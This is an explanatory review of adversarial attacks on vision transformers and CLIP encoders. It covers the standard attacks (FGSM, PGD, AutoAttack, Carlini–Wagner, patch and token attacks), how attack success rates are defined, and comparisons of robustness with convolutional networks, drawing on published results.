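# Adversarial robustness of vision transformers and CLIP models: attack success rates and the trade-off between selective attention and robustness

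## How these models classify images and how attacks on them are measured

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving correct answers when someone makes small, deliberately chosen changes to its input. In image recognition, these changes are often too faint to see. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) credit Christian Szegedy and colleagues with first noticing the problem. They also made Inception v3, a well-known image classifier, mislabel photographs by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

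Inception v3 is a convolutional network, which builds up its output from small neighbouring regions of the image. Vision transformers, and the CLIP models built on them, use layers of attention instead, but they are also vulnerable to adversarial attacks. The success rate depends on the model, the attack, the size of change allowed and how successes are counted, so a rate quoted without these details means little.

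### Patches, tokens and attention

A vision transformer (ViT) takes its architecture from language models. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) cut each image into square patches and treated each patch as a language model treats a word. An image of height H and width W yields HW/P² patches of P × P pixels, so a 224 × 224 photograph with 16-pixel patches yields 196. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values. The model multiplies these values by a learned matrix to get a fixed-length vector, the patch's token. It then adds a learned position vector, because the token doesn't otherwise record where the patch was in the image.

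The model also uses a class token, which doesn't correspond to any patch. It starts as a learned vector, is updated with information from the other tokens as it passes through the network, and ends up representing the whole image. A final layer converts it into one score per class, called a logit, and the model predicts the class with the highest score.

Names such as ViT-L/16 give the model size and patch size, here Large with 16-pixel patches. The Base model has 12 layers and represents each token with 768 numbers, while the Large model has 24 layers and uses 1,024 numbers per token. Each layer has an attention step, which mixes information between tokens, followed by a small network that processes each token separately. Both steps add their input to their output, so a disturbance in a token also passes forward directly, whatever the attention step does with it.

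For the attention step, stack the tokens as the rows of a matrix X. The output is

$$\mathrm{Attention}(X) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

where Q = XW^Q, K = XW^K and V = XW^V are the queries, keys and values, and the three W matrices are learned. The product QKᵀ contains the dot product of every token's query with every token's key, a raw score for how relevant the second token is to the first. The number d is the length of each query and key, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores from growing merely because the vectors are long. Softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The resulting table of weights is the attention map, and multiplying it by V replaces each token with a weighted average of all the values.

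Softmax lets attention concentrate on the highest-scoring tokens. Scores of 2, 0 and 0 become weights of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, while scores of 4, 0 and 0 become about 0.96, 0.02 and 0.02. Each ViT-Base layer has 12 attention heads, which compute separate sets of weights in parallel. In every head, from the first layer on, any token can draw on any other.

### How CLIP classifies without task training

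An ordinary ViT can only assign images to the classes it was trained on. CLIP avoids this limit by comparing images with text. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained an image encoder and a text encoder together on 400 million image–caption pairs from the internet, in batches of 32,768 pairs. Training raised the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) between the encoders' output vectors for each image and its own caption, and lowered it for every mismatched pair in the batch.

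To classify a photograph, the user writes a prompt for each candidate class, such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat". The text encoder turns every prompt into a vector, the image encoder does the same for the photograph, and the class whose prompt lies closest to the image wins. This is zero-shot classification: nobody has trained the model on that list of classes. In the notation of Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (a VLM is a vision-language model), the probability of class i is

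$$p(y_i \mid x) = \frac{\exp(\tau \cos(z_v, z_{t,i}))}{\sum_j \exp(\tau \cos(z_v, z_{t,j}))}$$

with z_v the image vector, z_{t,i} the vector of the i-th prompt and τ a learned multiplier. The best CLIP model reached 76.2% on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes, without using any of its 1.28 million labelled training images. Wording matters a little. Radford and colleagues gained 1.3 points on ImageNet by writing "A photo of a {label}." in place of the bare class name, and another 3.5 by averaging the vectors of 80 different prompts.

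With a large multiplier τ, a small change in similarity can reverse a confident prediction. Suppose an image has a cosine similarity of 0.28 with the dog prompt and 0.24 with the cat prompt. With τ at 100, the maximum Radford and colleagues allowed, the model gives "dog" a probability of 98%. A shift of little more than 0.02 in each similarity, in opposite directions, reverses the answer. The prompt vectors work as the fixed weights of a linear classifier, so an attacker only has to move the image vector. The list of classes is also part of the experimental setup, since it should be easier to push an image of a terrier across a boundary when the list contains a dozen other terriers than when the only alternative is "aeroplane".

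### The attack budget

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make the model err. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines it only for images that the model classifies correctly before the change. The altered image must still be a valid image, get a different label and lie within a distance ε of the original, where ε is called the attack budget.

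Researchers usually measure the distance in one of two ways. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single colour value. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If only two values change, one by 3 and the other by 4, the ℓ∞ norm is 4 and the ℓ2 norm is 5.

Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to between 0 and 1. One colour step is then 1/255, or about 0.004, and a budget of 4/255 under ℓ∞ lets every value in the image change by up to four steps at once. Some papers give budgets as decimals, where 0.031 is roughly 8/255 and 0.062 roughly 16/255. The size of a step also depends on the scale a model uses. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) fooled the network GoogLeNet with an ε of 0.007, which is one colour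 step in GoogLeNet's numerical range but would be nearly two on the 0-to-1 scale.

An ℓ2 budget can only be interpreted alongside the image size. Changing every value of a 224 × 224 colour image by one step gives an ℓ2 norm of about 1.52. The same change gives 0.22 on the 32 × 32 images of CIFAR-10, a common test set with ten classes. Norms like ℓ2 are used to approximate how different two images look to a person. Carlini and Wagner cite earlier work that found these approximations reasonable, but add that no distance measure matches human perception perfectly.

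Goodfellow and colleagues used a weighted sum, the basic operation of a neural network, to explain why changing each value by one step can be enough to do harm. If the sum has n inputs and the weights have average size m, shifting every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the sum by εmn. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so with weights of size 0.01 and ε = 1/255, the sum moves by 5.9. Random noise of the same size would typically move it by only about 0.015, because most of the changes cancel out. Because an attack coordinates its changes, a model that withstands noise can still fail under attack.

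### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the whole model, including its trained parameters, and can compute gradients through it. In a black-box attack, the attacker cannot see the parameters. *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples Supplemental Material* divides black-box attackers into two groups. A query-based attacker sends altered images to the model and uses its outputs to guide the attack. In the supplement's tests, this attacker could make up to 10,000 queries per image and saw only the predicted label. A transfer attacker trains a substitute model and runs a white-box attack on it, hoping the resulting images also fool the target.

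White-box attacks normally succeed more often than transfer attacks. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) built a CIFAR-10 network that kept 46% accuracy against their strongest white-box attack and 64% against transfer attacks. White-box results are a better measure of a model's sensitivity, because a failed transfer attack may only show that the substitute model was a poor match for the target.

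Attackers also differ in their goal. An untargeted attack is after any wrong answer, a targeted attack after one particular wrong answer.

### The main attacks

The simplest white-box attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

Here L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output gets worse, θ stands for the model's parameters, and y is the correct label. The gradient shows whether increasing each colour value would raise or lower the loss, and how fast. The formula uses only the sign of the gradient, moving every value up or down by the full budget. If the loss changed linearly with the colour values, this would be the best possible ℓ∞ attack. The attack takes one backward pass through the network.

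In a deep network the loss does not rise in a straight line, and a single long step can miss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short ones:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\right)$$

The step size is α, and Π is the projection, which moves any value outside the budget back to its edge. For example, with a colour value of 100, a budget of 4 and an α of 1, a gradient that keeps pointing up raises the value to 104. It stays there because the projection undoes the fifth step. If the gradient changes direction on the way, the attack moves the value back down, which FGSM cannot do. Attackers often start from a random point inside the budget and may repeat the run from several such points. The supplement on vision transformers used 20 steps of 0.00155 under a budget of 0.031 on CIFAR-10, just enough to move a value from its original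 level to the edge of the budget.

The loss used in a PGD attack differs between ViTs and CLIP models. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (Takahashi, Yamabe and colleagues, 2025) studies a variant of attention that subtracts one attention map from another. Its attacks on ViTs raise the usual classification loss (cross-entropy), while its attacks on CLIP lower the cosine similarity between the image and its class prompt. This pushes the image away from the right description, but not towards any particular wrong one.

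PGD is not guaranteed to find a successful perturbation when one exists. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images and found that the final losses were tightly clustered, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Their evidence came from small networks and small images, but *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack.

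Croce and Hein showed how PGD can fail. When a model is extremely confident, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero. PGD then stalls, and the model looks robust when it is only overconfident. A badly chosen step size can also make PGD fail. To address these problems, they built AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds. The first, APGD-CE, is PGD on the cross-entropy loss with a step size that halves when progress stalls. The second, targeted APGD-DLR, uses a loss that does not change when the logits are rescaled, and aims at nine wrong classes in turn. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It tries up to 5,000 random changes per image and keeps the ones that help.

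Using several different attacks exposes weaknesses that a single attack can miss. One CIFAR-10 defence kept 89.48% accuracy under APGD-CE but 0.00% under the full set of attacks. Another kept its full 79.28% accuracy under FAB but fell to 20.44% under Square Attack. Croce and Hein tested 49 deterministic models (those with no random component) and found 48 less robust than their makers had reported, 13 of them by more than ten percentage points.

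Researchers who report AutoAttack results have not always run all of its attacks. The averages that Nie and colleagues label "AutoAttack" in their main comparison match those they list for just one of its attacks, APGD-CE. The full set could only have given the same accuracy or a lower one.

The Carlini–Wagner attack looks for the smallest change to an image that causes an error, whereas PGD looks for the worst error within a fixed budget. It minimises the sum of the change's size and a penalty that stays positive until the wrong class scores highest, and it finds the right balance between the two by repeated trial. Carlini and Wagner used it to break a defence called defensive distillation on 100% of images, after earlier attacks had succeeded on 0.5%. A success rate for this kind of attack is hard to interpret without the size of the change, since almost any model will fail if the size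 is unlimited. Papers also differ in how they measure that size. Takahashi and colleagues run the attack under ℓ2, while Nie and colleagues list "C&W" results at the ℓ∞-style budgets 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255.

In a patch attack, the attacker alters only a small square of the image, and the square's width replaces ε as the measure of the attack's strength. The pixels inside the square can usually take any value, so it is plainly visible. Takahashi and colleagues generate the square with PGD and place it at random in the image. A 16 × 16 square covers about 0.5% of a 224 × 224 image and overlaps at most four of a ViT/16's patches, but those four can affect every other token through self-attention.

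### Attack success rate and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a given attack and budget. Both are fractions of the whole test set, so they are easy to compare across papers.

Attack success rate (ASR) is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts, but papers define success differently. Takahashi and colleagues count a success whenever the prediction differs from the one for the clean image, even if the clean prediction was wrong. The supplement on vision transformers counts the share of samples that end up misclassified, so a robust accuracy of 26% becomes a success rate of 74%. Croce and Hein's definition of an adversarial example leads to a stricter count that leaves out images the model already got wrong. As Carlini and Wagner remark,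 a classifier with 80% accuracy gets the other 20% of cases wrong without any change to the image, and it is odd to credit an attacker with those.

Nie and colleagues supply figures for a worked conversion. Averaged over 16 datasets, an undefended CLIP model has a clean accuracy of 69.8% and a robust accuracy of 1.6% under PGD at 1/255. Picture 1,000 images, then, of which the model gets 698 right at first and 16 right under attack. The attack has broken 682 of the 698, and

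$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{69.8 - 1.6}{69.8} \approx 97.7\%$$

on correctly classified images. This assumes that all 16 survivors were right to begin with. It is also a ratio of two averages, which can differ somewhat from the average of 16 separate rates. The other definitions give other numbers for the same attack on the same model:

| Images counted as attempts | What counts as a success | Success rate |
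|---|---|---|
| Only those first classified correctly | Wrong answer under attack | 682 of 698, or 97.7% |
| All | Wrong answer under attack | 984 of 1,000, or 98.4% |
| All | Answer differs from the clean one | 682 to 984 of 1,000, or 68.2% to 98.4% |

The last row is a range because the two accuracies do not determine how many of the 302 images misclassified before the attack changed label. An attack that pushes an image away from its true class may leave an already wrong label unchanged.

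The first two definitions give nearly the same result when a strong attack is used on a weak model, but they differ more when the model resists the attack. For example, a model might have 60% clean accuracy and 57% robust accuracy after adversarial fine-tuning (further training on attacked images). The attack overturns 3 of every 60 correct answers, or 5%, but 43% of all images end up misclassified. Someone who mistook the 43% for the share of correct answers overturned would think a fairly robust model was close to useless.

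The choice of attack can affect the results more than the choice of definition. At 2/255, the same undefended CLIP model keeps 0.2% accuracy under AutoAttack's DLR component, 27.7% under FAB and 26.9% under Square Attack. These correspond to success rates of about 99.7%, 60.3% and 61.5% on correctly classified images. Each rate is a lower bound on the model's weakness, since a better attack might have succeeded on the remaining images.

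### The local Lipschitz constant

Success rates record whether the answer flipped. To see how strongly a model, or a single layer inside it, reacts to a small change, researchers use the local Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a function can magnify a small change near a given input. For a function f, an input x and changes ξ no larger than some small radius r,

$$L(x) = \sup_{0 < \|\xi\| \le r} \frac{\|f(x+\xi) - f(x)\|}{\|\xi\|}$$

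where "sup" means the largest value the ratio can reach or approach. If a change of size 0.01 moves the output by 0.05, and no other small change does proportionally more, the constant is 0.05/0.01 = 5.

A global Lipschitz constant covers all possible inputs, so it can be far larger than the constant near a typical image. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, a review by Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), describes two properties that make these constants useful. First, for a smooth function with a single output, the constant over a convex region equals the largest size of the gradient there, and FGSM and PGD exploit the gradient. Second, when one function feeds into another, the constant of the combination is at most the product of the two constants. Layers with constants 2 and 3 together magnify a change by a factor of at most 6, and possibly much less, because the direction that the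 first layer stretches most may not be the one that the second stretches most.

The constant and the model's margin, which is the correct class's lead over its nearest rival, together limit how small a successful attack can be. If the margin is 0.3 and has a local constant of 5, no change to the image smaller than 0.3/5 = 0.06 can alter the model's answer, provided 0.06 lies within the radius r. A model with a large constant is not necessarily easy to attack, because its margins may also be large.

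Computing the exact value for a deep network is rarely practical, so experimenters estimate it. Takahashi and colleagues apply random changes of up to 8/255 and measure how far the attention map moves. This sampling gives a lower bound, which may be loose. Even a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so a random change is very unlikely to be close to the one that moves the map most.

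## How often attacks succeed against ordinary vision transformers

White-box attacks almost always succeed against a vision transformer trained without a defence once the budget reaches about one colour step. In 2021, several groups reached opposite conclusions about whether transformers resist attack better than convolutional networks. Most of the disagreement concerns budgets below one colour step, where attacks still fail often enough for models to differ.

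### Success rates as the budget grows

In *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs*, Benz, Ham and colleagues (2021) ran 20-step PGD at five perturbation budgets on photographs from a 2017 attack competition. The table gives the attack's success rates against two transformers and ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network with about 25 million parameters.

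| Budget | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1/255 | 22.6% | 22.8% | 35.8% |
| 0.3/255 | 63.6% | 60.1% | 86.3% |
| 0.5/255 | 86.5% | 80.9% | 97.9% |
| 1/255 | 97.5% | 95.8% | 99.5% |
| 3/255 | 99.9% | 100% | 100% |

These rates include images that the model misclassified before the attack, which make up 9.3% of the set for ViT-B/16 and 7.0% for ResNet-50. If those images stay misclassified, the attack success rates on correctly classified images at 0.3/255 are about 60% for ViT-B/16 and 85% for ResNet-50. The transformer's rate is then lower by about 25 points at 0.3/255 and about two points at 1/255.

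Counting already misclassified images as successful attacks also explains why some transformers look weaker than ResNets at the smallest budget, an oddity Benz and colleagues point out. At 0.1/255, the attack success rate is 44.9% against a ViT-L/16 trained only on ImageNet and 35.8% against ResNet-50. But the ViT-L/16 misclassified 20.8% of the images before the attack. On images that each model classified correctly, the rates are about 30% and 31%.

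Saving a picture as an ordinary image file erases changes made within a budget of 0.3/255, because it rounds every colour value to the nearest multiple of 1/255. An attacker would have to feed the altered values directly to the model. Results at such budgets are useful for comparing how sensitive models are, but of little use for judging practical danger.

At larger budgets, strong attacks leave almost no difference between models. Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021), in *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, attacked images that each model had classified correctly, with ε at 0.031 on CIFAR-10 and 0.062 on ImageNet. The Carlini–Wagner attack and APGD, the PGD variant used in AutoAttack, succeeded on 100% of them for every transformer and every convolutional network. One-step FGSM was weaker. On ImageNet it left ViT-L/16 with 27.9% accuracy, ResNet-50 with 11.8%,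 and BiT-M-R152x4, a large pretrained convolutional network, with 60.9%. PGD reduced all three to 0.0%, so the BiT model's apparent robustness came from the weakness of FGSM.

### Transformers against convolutional networks

Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021) make the best-known case that transformers are more robust than convolutional networks, in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*. They took publicly available models, each tuned by its own developers, and attacked them on 1,000 ImageNet images. Under AutoAttack at ε = 0.001, about a quarter of one step on the 0–255 colour scale, ViT-S/16 kept 48.1% accuracy and a ResNet-50 variant kept 13.2%. At 0.003 they kept 6.0% and 0.2%, and at 0.01 both fell to 0%.

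Transformers are not always more robust than convolutional networks. Swin-S, a transformer whose attention works within local windows, kept 7.9% under AutoAttack at a budget of 0.001, while ConvNeXt-S, a convolutional network that borrows design features from transformers, kept 15.9%. Swin-S did much better under 40-step PGD at the same budget, keeping 40.0%, compared with 55.4% for ViT-S/16. Shao and colleagues write that convolutional networks reached at most 30.0% in that PGD test, but their table lists 42.4% for ConvNeXt-S.

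*Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) argues that such comparisons mix up the effects of architecture with those of model size and training. Bai, Mei and colleagues trained ResNet-50 and DeiT-S, a transformer with 22 million parameters, on ImageNet for 100 epochs each. The two models reached almost the same clean accuracy, 76.9% and 76.8%. Under AutoAttack with perturbations of up to 0.001, accuracy fell to 22.1% for DeiT-S and 17.8% for ResNet-50. This gap of about four points is much smaller than the 35 points Shao and colleagues had found between their two models. At 4/255, both models' accuracy fell to 0.0%.

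Even this pair did not share a full training recipe. DeiT-S was trained with a different optimiser and strong data augmentation (random alterations and mixtures of the training images), because it overfits without them. The recipe can matter more than the architecture. Shao and colleagues tested a DeiT-S that its developers had trained partly to imitate another network, and it kept 43.1% at the same budget, nearly twice as much as Bai's version. That gap is about five times as wide as the one between Bai's transformer and convolutional network, though training may not explain all of it because the test images also differed.

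Shao and colleagues argue that training every model with one common recipe could favour some models over others. This is a reasonable concern, and comparing models as released is what someone choosing between downloadable models needs. But a common recipe is needed to test whether attention itself makes a model harder to attack, and comparisons of that kind provide little evidence that it does.

The experiments on adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacked images, show how sensitive the comparison is to small choices. Bai and colleagues trained both models on images attacked at 4/255 and tested them at the same budget:

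| Model | Clean accuracy | 100-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with ReLU | 66.77% | 32.26% | 26.41% |
| ResNet-50 with GELU | 67.38% | 40.27% | 35.51% |
| DeiT-S with GELU | 66.50% | 40.32% | 35.50% |

A network applies an activation function to the numbers inside its layers. ResNets normally use ReLU, which has a sharp corner at zero, and transformers normally use GELU, which is smooth. Swapping one for the other removed the transformer's nine-point lead under AutoAttack.

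Other parts of the training recipe did not transfer between the two architectures. ResNet-50's adversarial training collapsed with the transformer's optimiser, and DeiT-S trained with ResNet-50's recipe fell to 59.9% clean accuracy and 31.9% accuracy under PGD. DeiT-S also failed at first with its own recipe, with only about 4% accuracy under five-step PGD. Phasing in the data augmentation over the first ten epochs raised that to about 44%.

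Larger transformers are not reliably more robust either. Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges (2021), in *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks*, used 1,000 images that all their models classified correctly. PGD at 1/255 succeeded least often against the small ViT-S/16, while the ResNets were about as robust as ViT-L/16 and more robust than ViT-B/16. Under FGSM at the same budget, ViT-L/16 was the most robust, followed by the ResNets and then the two smaller transformers. Shao and colleagues' AutoAttack results at 0.001 show no consistent trend with size, with the Small, Base and Large models keeping 48.1%, 39.8% and 46.6% accuracy.

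Aldahdooh and colleagues found that a PGD attack at 4/255 fooled the three plain ViTs on 98.8% to 99.9% of images and ResNet-50 on 98.7%. These results don't support their conclusion that transformers are more robust than convolutional networks.

### Fine detail and low frequencies

A common explanation for the transformers' lead at small budgets is that they rely less on fine detail. An image can be split into low frequencies, which carry broad shapes and gradual shading, and high frequencies, which carry edges and grain. Shao and colleagues computed PGD perturbations and filtered out part of each one's frequency range before adding it to the image. With ε at 0.01, the high-frequency part alone cut the ResNet-50 variant to 3.3% accuracy but left ViT-B/16 with 33.4%. The low-frequency part affected both similarly, leaving the ResNet-50 variant with 59.0% and ViT-B/16 with 55.8%.

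They also found that adding a convolutional front end to a transformer restores the sensitivity. Under AutoAttack with a perturbation size of 0.001, ViT-B/16's accuracy fell from 75.7% to 39.8%. For a version that took ResNet features as input, it fell from 84.0% to 27.7%.

The filtering test is weaker evidence about low-frequency attacks than it seems. The low-frequency filter let through about 2% of the frequency components and the high-frequency filter about 73%, so the low-frequency perturbations had far fewer components with which to cause harm. PGD also generated the perturbations before the filtering, without targeting either range.

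JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, counters attacks on ResNet-50 better than attacks on ViT-B/16. Aldahdooh and colleagues compressed images attacked with PGD at 4/255 and classified them again. ResNet-50's error rate fell from 98.7% to 27.9%, but ViT-B/16's fell only from 99.5% to 90.2%, so much of what fools the transformer survives the loss of fine detail. Compression doesn't reliably protect ResNet-50 either, since its error rate rose back to 85.4% when the attack took such processing into account.

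Kim, Kim and Lee, in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective*, argue that ordinary attacks are biased against convolutional networks because they mostly disturb high frequencies. They built an attack that can alter the waves directly. The Fourier transform describes each wave by its magnitude, or strength, and its phase, which fixes where its crests lie in the image. A phase attack shifts the crests and then turns the result back into an ordinary picture. It looks for the altered image X′ that minimises

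$$\lambda \, L_2(X', X) - \mathrm{CE}(f(X'), y)$$

where L₂ measures the difference from the original image X, CE is the classification loss of the model f for the correct label y, and λ sets how heavily the attack weighs staying close to the original.

Phase changes have no natural ε, so Kim and colleagues compared attacks at equal image quality. They measured quality mainly by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which falls as distortion grows. Changing every colour value by one step gives a PSNR of about 48 decibels.

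Changing pixels directly was the strongest attack on both ResNets tested, while changing phase was the strongest on ViT-B, ViT-L and Swin-B. At distortions large enough for high success rates, phase attacks worked better on transformers than on ResNets, which reverses the usual ranking. Above roughly 45 to 50 decibels, the ViTs and ResNets were about equally vulnerable to phase attacks. Limiting the phase attack to the highest frequencies made it stronger against ResNet-50 and weaker against ViT-B.

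A further test by Kim and colleagues helps explain this. They combined the phases of one image with the magnitudes of another and asked each model to classify the mixture. ViT-B chose the class of the image that supplied the phases 33.92% of the time, compared with 2.04% for ResNet-50. An attacker has good reason to alter phase when a model depends on it so heavily. The vulnerability also depends on training. A DeiT-S trained to imitate a convolutional network was more vulnerable to pixel changes, like a ResNet, while one trained without that teacher was more vulnerable to phase changes.

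### Attacks on a few tokens

Because a transformer turns each patch into a token, an attacker can concentrate the whole change on one token. In *A Few Adversarial Tokens Can Break Vision Transformers*, Joshi, Akula and colleagues measured how strongly the loss responds to the pixels in each patch, then used repeated gradient steps to change only the patches with the largest response. They set no limit on how much the pixels in those patches could change. Each 16 × 16 patch lined up with the model's grid, so changing one patch altered exactly one token.

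The table shows some of their results for one patch. The last column is calculated from the two accuracies, on the assumption that the attack never corrects a wrong answer.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Success rate on correct images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 85.0% | 59.5% | 30% |
| DeiT3-Small (transformer) | 81.5% | 21.3% | 74% |
| Swin-Base (transformer) | 85.1% | 73.1% | 14% |
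| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 80.1% | 38.3% | 52% |
| ConvNeXtv2-Base (convolutional) | 86.7% | 64.5% | 26% |

Joshi and colleagues conclude that transformers are much more sensitive to token attacks than the best convolutional networks. That holds for DeiT3-Small against ConvNeXtv2-Base, but the plain ViT did better than ResNet-50, and Swin-Base did best of the five. The evidence for their conclusion is stronger when the attacker can change more tokens. Transformer accuracy dropped sharply with as few as four changed tokens, and convolutional networks generally did better at the larger token budgets. CLIP models did even worse than these transformers.

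Transformers resisted patch attacks about as well as convolutional networks, or better, when each altered square was smaller than a token, but they fell behind as the squares approached full token size. One possible reason is that a partly altered token still contains some unaltered pixels.

Swin may do well because it depends less on any single token. Its tokens exchange information within windows that shift from layer to layer. Joshi and colleagues trained versions with different shifts and attacked them with 16-pixel patches. Accuracy under attack was 33.5% with no shift, 42.5% with a shift of two, and 38.1% with a shift of three. Some mixing across window borders seems to improve robustness, but a larger shift does not always improve it further.

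Training can matter more than architecture for patch attacks, too. Bai and colleagues used an attack that pastes up to four textured patches onto an image, covering at most 10% of it. DeiT-S kept 47.7% accuracy and ResNet-50 only 19.7%. But DeiT-S had been trained with CutMix, a form of augmentation that pastes a piece of one training image into another, so its training images already contained foreign patches. When ResNet-50 was also trained with CutMix, it kept 49.1%, and adding a second kind of augmentation raised this to 52.4%.

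### Transfer between model families

To see how well attacks transfer, Mahmood and colleagues used 1,000 images per pair of models, all of which both models had classified correctly. For each pair they reported the best of three attacks. These are some of the success rates on ImageNet, at ε = 0.062:

| Images made to fool | Tested on ViT-B/16 | Tested on ViT-L/16 | Tested on ResNet-50 | Tested on ResNet-152 |
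|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | – | 89.1% | 44.0% | 40.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.8% | 18.8% | – | 86.7% |

Attacks transfer well within a model family and much less well between families. They also transfer better from transformers to ResNets than the other way round. Benz and colleagues also found this asymmetry with perturbations of 16/255, reporting success rates of 31.7% from ViT-B/16 to ResNet-50 and 17.7% in the opposite direction. ViT-B/16 misclassified about half of the images in that 17.7% even without an attack.

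One defence that uses this poor transfer is to keep one model from each family and pick one at random for every image. An attack that always works on ViT-L/16 and transfers to a BiT model 26.3% of the time would succeed against the random pair about 63% of the time on average. But Mahmood and colleagues succeeded 91.8% of the time on ImageNet by combining the gradients of both models and weighting the transformer's gradient by its attention. The defence worked better against an attacker who could only query the models, raising robust accuracy on ImageNet by 32.1 points.

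Transfer attacks can still succeed often. In *Manipulating the Mind's Eye* (AAAI 2026), Zheng, Li and Liu used the transformer CaiT-S to make adversarial images with a perturbation budget of 16/255. The images fooled ViT-B 79.4% of the time and ResNet-50 49.7% of the time. The source model and attack differ from those of 2021, so these rates don't measure progress since then. They do show that an attacker using a transformer can fool ResNet-50, a convolutional network, on about half of the images it would otherwise classify correctly.

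### Model size, training data and results since 2025

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest recent comparison, covering 36 models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. It measured attack success rates on images that each model first classified correctly, and averaged them over six kinds of change, including random shifts in colour and brightness, geometric masks laid over the picture, common corruptions and artistic renditions.

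With N the number of parameters and D the number of training images, they fitted two separate lines to the average success rate in per cent:

$$\mathrm{ASR} = 141.18 - 13.39 \log_{10} N \qquad\qquad \mathrm{ASR} = 55.53 - 3.16 \log_{10} D$$

A model ten times as large thus has a success rate 13.4 points lower on average, and ten times as much data goes with a drop of 3.2 points. But large models usually train on large datasets, and the two logarithms had a correlation of 0.59. A joint fit separates them:

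$$\mathrm{ASR} = 137.67 - 12.53 \log_{10} N - 0.46 \log_{10} D$$

The effect of size hardly changes, while the effect of data nearly disappears. Size may also reflect other factors, such as newer training methods. The largest DINOv2 model, a transformer with 1.14 billion parameters trained on 142 million curated images, had the lowest attack success rate, at 10.3%, compared with the roughly 20% predicted from size alone. Zimmerli and colleagues take such cases as a sign that data quality matters more than quantity.

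These results do not show resistance to PGD or AutoAttack. Zimmerli and colleagues call their changes black-box attacks, but most are fixed or random alterations not optimised against the model, and many are plainly visible. A model that withstands masks and odd colours well can still fail on a change of one colour step chosen using its gradients. They leave gradient-based attacks to future work, so their data cannot show whether the same scaling holds for those attacks.

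White-box attacks on undefended models show little sign of having become harder. The undefended CLIP model that Nie and colleagues tested in 2026 lost nearly all its accuracy at 1/255. The 35.5% accuracy that an adversarially trained DeiT-S kept under AutoAttack at 4/255 is a 2021 baseline and shouldn't be taken for today's best result. Zimmerli and colleagues cite 2023 work by Naman Singh, Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein in which larger models generally had higher robust accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack. RobustBench, a public ranking that uses AutoAttack by default, tracks the best results for such defended models.

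## How often attacks succeed against pretrained CLIP encoders

Undefended CLIP encoders are about as easy to fool as ordinary vision transformers. A white-box attack that changes each colour value in an image by at most one step reduces their accuracy to almost zero. The attacker doesn't need to know the correct label, the list of classes or the task. The same altered image can also mislead other models that use the encoder, including captioning systems and chatbots.

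### Accuracy at one to four colour steps

PGD at 1/255 cuts undefended CLIP's average accuracy from 69.8% to 1.6%. Nie and colleagues measured 0.0% at 2/255 and 4/255 in *What Makes VLMs Robust?*. Their 16 datasets include everyday objects, car models, satellite images and tissue samples.

They also tested retrieval, in which CLIP ranks captions by how well they match a photograph. On Flickr30k, a set of captioned photographs, the first caption was correct for 86.0% of unaltered images but only 0.4% of images attacked at 2/255. The share of images with a correct caption anywhere in the top ten fell from 99.2% to 1.2%, so the attack did more than move one similar caption above the correct one.

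In *Contrastive Spectral Rectification*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran ten-step PGD at 1/255 against three CLIP models on the same 16 datasets. The averages below for ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14 are calculated from their results for four groups of datasets. The success rates assume that the attack never corrects a wrong answer.

| CLIP model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD at 1/255 | Success rate on correct images |
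|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 60.5% | 3.3% | 95% |
| ViT-B/16 | 63.6% | 1.0% | 98% |
| ViT-L/14 | 69.8% | 1.7% | 98% |

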